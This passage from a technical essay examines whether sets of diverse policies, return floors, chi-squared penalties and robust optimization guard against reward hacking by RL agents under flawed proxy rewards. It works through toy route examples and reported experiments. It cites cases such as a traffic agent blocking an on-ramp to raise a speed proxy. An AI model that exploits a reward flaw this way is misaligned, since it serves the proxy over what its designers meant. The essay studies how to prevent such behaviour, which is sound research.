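which requires x to be at least 0.754. Mixing left with right requires even more, 0.822. Every admissible policy therefore goes left at least 75% of the time, and the best true return among them is 0.754 × 0.1 + 0.246 × 0.8 = 0.27. More policies or better tests cannot improve on this, because no good policy meets the floor.

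When returns are positive, a policy that does the intended task meets the return constraint only if the exploit's proxy return is at most 1/α times as high, which is about 11% higher at α = 0.9 and twice as high at α = 0.5. The constraint can therefore protect against flaws in the proxy that slightly favour the wrong behaviour, but not against flaws that strongly favour it.

The floor can also move during training, because DOMiNO estimates v* from its first policy. If that policy initially takes only the middle route, v* is 0.95 and the floor is 0.855, so the other policies can also avoid the exploit. Once the first policy finds the left route, with its reward of 1.6, the floor jumps to 1.44 and the multipliers push the other policies towards the exploit. The sudden changes reported in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* suggest that such jumps could happen in practice.

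Lowering α brings the good routes back. Always going middle qualifies once α is at most 0.59, and always going right once it is at most 0.44. But a low floor discards the proxy's correct information along with its errors. Suppose there are 20 more routes with a proxy value of 0.7 and a true value of zero. At α = 0.43, all 20 qualify, along with the original three. Any two pure routes are equally far apart, so the most diverse set of ten is an arbitrary choice from the 23. If the ten are chosen at random, the set contains neither of the two good routes 31% of the time.

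Another option is to fix the floor at 90% of the return of a policy that someone has checked. If that policy always takes the middle route, the floor stays at 0.855 however much reward the left route gives. This option requires a policy that the designer already trusts, as do several of the methods below.

### What a covering set guarantees

A set of policies does come with a guarantee if it covers the admissible region well. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, w·φ, so that a policy's true return is w·ψ. Suppose also that every admissible policy has successor features within a distance ε of some member's. Let ψ* belong to the admissible policy with the highest true return, and let ψᵢ belong to the member nearest to it. Then

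w·ψ* − w·ψᵢ = w·(ψ* − ψᵢ) ≤ ‖w‖ ‖ψ* − ψᵢ‖ ≤ ‖w‖ε.

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The best member of the set therefore loses at most ‖w‖ε compared with the best admissible policy. This holds for every w, so the designer does not need to know the true reward during training.

In the first flawed-reward example, the admissible policy farthest from the set is 0.47 from its nearest member, and ‖w‖ is 1.21, so the loss is at most 0.47 × 1.21 ≈ 0.57. Because route probabilities add up to one, subtracting the same amount from all three true values changes every return equally and leaves the loss unchanged. Subtracting their mean, 0.6, gives weights of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which have length 0.62 and lower the bound to 0.29. The actual loss is only 0.02, because the best admissible policy, (0, 0.8, 0.2), earns 0.82 and the middle route earns 0.80.

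The condition can also be weakened to require only that every admissible policy lie within ε of a mixture of members, because under any linear reward the best member does at least as well as any mixture. This reduces the distance in the example to 0.27 and the bound to 0.17. A set that contains every corner of the admissible region loses nothing. The region in the example has four corners, and the varied set of three policies includes only two of them.

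Policies that are far apart do not necessarily cover the region. DOMiNO's Van der Waals reward is zero once each policy is ℓ₀ from its nearest neighbour, even if all ten are in one part of the region. A method that always adds the admissible policy farthest from the existing ones is safer. The distance from the next policy to its nearest existing one is the covering distance ε, so the designer can stop when it is small enough. This assumes that training finds the farthest policy, but that search is a convex maximization and can stop at a local maximum.

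The guarantee assumes that the tasks of interest are linear combinations of the features φ, as Zahavy and colleagues state openly. If the true reward also has a part that the features miss, and that part never exceeds η in absolute value, the possible loss grows by up to 2η. In Osei's grid, features that didn't record rugs or deliveries would leave out almost everything that matters.

Covering also requires more policies as the number of features grows. Covering a ball of radius R in m dimensions takes at least (R/ε)ᵐ balls of radius ε, because their combined volume must be at least that of the large ball. When ε is half of R, this means at least 1,024 policies for ten independent features and over 16 million for 24. The weaker condition on mixtures can reduce the number of policies needed, but that number can still grow exponentially with the number of features.

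Hedayatian and colleagues trained populations of 8 to 64 policies on Humanoid with the same total amount of experience. Increasing the population eightfold raised the Vendi Score only from 3.76 to 6.97. Average return fell at 64 policies, when each had half as much experience as in the default population of 32.

Finally, the guarantee is only relative to other admissible policies. When the proxy reward for left is 1.6, even a perfect covering at α = 0.9 gets a true reward of at most 0.27.

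### Hackable rewards and finite sets

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy reward is safe to optimize. They call two rewards hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. They prove that on the set of all policies, two rewards are not hackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same return.

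The same result holds when we consider only policies whose proxy return is within a fixed amount of the best. Both returns are linear in the occupancy, so their contours are flat. Unless the contours are parallel, some direction raises one return and lowers the other, and any region with volume contains a small step in that direction. Requiring a minimum proxy return can therefore limit the damage, but it cannot make an imperfect proxy unhackable.

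Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies with at least two different occupancies, some proxy ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing any pair. The two rankings differ only in which policies are tied.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally valuable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable on the eight deterministic policies. One that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The two-room proxy also becomes hackable if policies can be random. Always cleaning just the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0, while cleaning just the attic half the time has a return of 0.5 under both, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

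Training ten policies instead of one does not by itself make a proxy safe. By the theorem, some unhackable proxy exists for a given finite set of policies, but the designer's proxy may not be one. In the varied set from the three-route task, for example, the proxy ranks left above middle, while the true reward ranks middle above left. Training also searches an infinite space of policies before it arrives at a finite set.

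Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. A varied set suits this advice because if one policy fails validation, there are others to try. Skalse and colleagues also stress that their definition of hackability is strict, so a hackable proxy won't necessarily go wrong.

### Staying close to known behaviour

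Another response is to limit how far a policy can move from a base policy whose behaviour people already accept. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a lower true return than the base policy does.

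In one traffic simulation, average speed was a good proxy for short journey times under ordinary driving. But an agent controlling some of the cars learned to block a motorway on-ramp, which sped up traffic on the motorway while the cars on the ramp stood still.

Their method maximizes

proxy return − λ√χ², where χ² = Σ d(s,a)²/d_base(s,a) − 1.

Here d is the policy's occupancy and d_base is the base policy's. The χ² divergence is zero if the two are equal and becomes very large if the policy often visits pairs that the base policy rarely visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

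true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where the gains are relative to the base policy, r is the correlation, and each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. The bound suggests setting λ = σ_proxy√(1 − r²), so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty.

This guarantee does not apply to the original three-route example, where the proxy ranks the routes in exactly the wrong order and the correlation is negative for every base policy. The varied set still contained a good policy there, because the middle route's proxy value was only slightly lower than the left route's.

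When left has a proxy reward of 1.6, the penalty gives a higher true return than the floor. Suppose the agent can also wait at the start, for zero reward under both the proxy and the true reward. The base policy waits half the time, goes middle 49% of the time and left 1% of the time, and never goes right. The correlation between the two rewards is then 0.95. A policy that maximizes the proxy still always goes left, and its true return is 0.1, below the base policy's 0.39. With the penalty, the best policy goes middle 93% of the time and left 7%, and its true return is 0.75, compared with at most 0.27 under a floor of α = 0.9. But it never goes right, although right is the best route, because the divergence is infinite for any policy that takes an action the base policy never takes.

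The experiments showed a similar pattern. The figures are median true returns over five seeds, in thousands for traffic and glucose. In the language-model task, a large reward model provided the true reward and a small one provided the proxy.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
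| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

The penalty prevented a collapse in every task. In traffic and glucose monitoring, it also achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, it achieved only 11%, presumably because the best policies were far from the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that, in general, a weak base policy limits what the trained policy can achieve, but loosening the penalty allows it to exploit the flaw again.

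The table also doesn't show that Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with several values of λ and reported the one with the highest true return. This selection is much like choosing from a varied set using information that the proxy lacks, except that the candidates differ in how cautious they are.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that comparing occupancies worked better than comparing action probabilities, the method used in standard language-model training. In glucose monitoring, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In two tasks, penalizing differences in action probabilities did not improve on the base policy. DvD showed a related weakness in diversity measures that compare actions.

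### Training against every correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy for the worst reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Any such reward is then r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times an unknown part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If p is the policy's proxy return on this scale, the worst unknown part leaves a true return of

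r p − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − p²).

The new term p² reduces the penalty. It is the part of the divergence that comes from following the proxy itself, and the correlation already accounts for that part's effect on the true reward. In the example with waiting, the best policy under this formula goes left 3% of the time instead of 7%. Its true return and its guaranteed minimum are both 0.78.

In experiments on the same kinds of task, Liu and colleagues' method achieved better worst-case returns than Laidlaw's and remained competitive on the true reward. They chose r by worst-case return because Laidlaw and colleagues' way of choosing it requires the true reward, which a designer may not have. One version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This version was strongest when the worst-case reward used those features, but its advantage shrank when the evaluation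 used features missing from training, a weakness the covering guarantee shares.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an older approach, treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer meant in the situations they had in mind. Suppose a designer trains a robot on grass and dirt and never thinks about lava. Rewards that punish lava and rewards that ignore it lead to the same behaviour in training, so the robot should treat both as possible. If the robot later encounters lava, a cautious plan goes around it.

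Each of these methods produces one cautious policy, as worst-case-reward training can. A varied set could instead include one policy that goes through the lava and one that goes around it, and whoever tests them could then choose.

### Where variety and caution conflict

The diversity reward increases when a policy has features that the other policies lack, and the χ² penalty increases when it visits states and takes actions that are rare under the base policy. Unusual behaviour therefore tends to increase both. Exploits, such as blocking an on-ramp, are often unusual, so a search for variety may be more likely to find them. This is useful if someone tests the policies, but dangerous if the system deploys one without checking.

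If every policy's successor features must stay within a distance ρ of the base policy's, the policies can still differ from one another, but no two can be more than 2ρ apart. DOI and Dual-Force look for variety within a fixed divergence from an expert. When the reward is flawed, such a limit has an advantage over a floor on return, because raising the proxy value of an exploit does not change which policies qualify. But the limit also excludes good behaviour that the expert never tried.

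### Evidence from experiments

Ghasemi, Scope Crafts and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Plans are Better than One*, make the case for variety directly. Their planner knows one objective and shows a person a small set of policies, and the person picks one according to preferences the planner does not know. The set maximizes

average return + λ × average divergence between pairs of occupancies.

In mazes with nine rooms, the experiments used sets of six policies, matching the number of sensible door combinations. At λ = 2, several policies were nearly identical. At λ = 8, the policies used many more of the doors, but return began to fall sharply because in some trials the objective favoured policies that never reached the goal. The experiments measured only the known return and the diversity. They did not include choosing a policy or scoring one on a hidden objective.

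GX-Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They trained a small language model, Gemma 2B, on maths problems with eight judges per problem. Each judge rewarded a single target answer, and six, three or one of the eight had the right target. The model had no information about which judges were right. To score a set of sampled answers, training took the highest reward each judge gave to any answer in the set, then averaged these rewards across the judges. On true correctness, this was more robust than ordinary training and two pessimistic methods, one using the lowest of the judges' rewards and the other using their average minus their standard deviation.

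Their theory explains why this can help. Suppose three of eight judges have the right answer and the other five agree on a wrong one. Ordinary training produces a policy that always gives the wrong answer. With sets of two, the best policy gives each answer in proportion to the number of judges who chose it, so a single sample is right 3/8 of the time, and at least one of two samples is right 61% of the time. If six judges were right and two agreed on a wrong answer, the same rule would lower the accuracy of a single sample from 100% to 75%.

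This is good evidence that a varied policy can withstand errors in a reward when the designer can represent their uncertainty about it. But at least one judge was right in every setting, so the true reward was always among those the model trained on. The results therefore do not show what happens when all the available rewards share a flaw that nobody anticipated. The method also trains a single policy, without successor features or a floor on return.

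Image generators provide weaker evidence. *iADD* (2026) took a method that already sought diversity and added a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty reduced over-optimization but also limited performance, and the version without it balanced reward and diversity better. That reward was the one used for training, so the comparison does not show which version people would prefer. *GARDO* notes that over-optimization reduces variety, so a lack of variety can be a result of exploiting a flaw in the reward as well as a reason the model keeps exploiting it.

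No experiment appears to have trained a varied set of near-optimal policies on a flawed reward, let a person or a separate test choose one, and scored that policy on the true reward. DOMiNO's adaptation tests changed the body or the environment but kept the reward correct, and the team of AlphaZero chess players also had the right goal. Both are indirect evidence that alternatives can help when a good test picks among them.

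Laidlaw and colleagues' tasks would suit the missing experiment, because each has a known proxy, a known true reward and a base policy. Researchers could first check whether any honest policy meets the floor at a given α. They could then compare a varied set with policies trained under different penalties, giving each method the same number of tests on the true reward.
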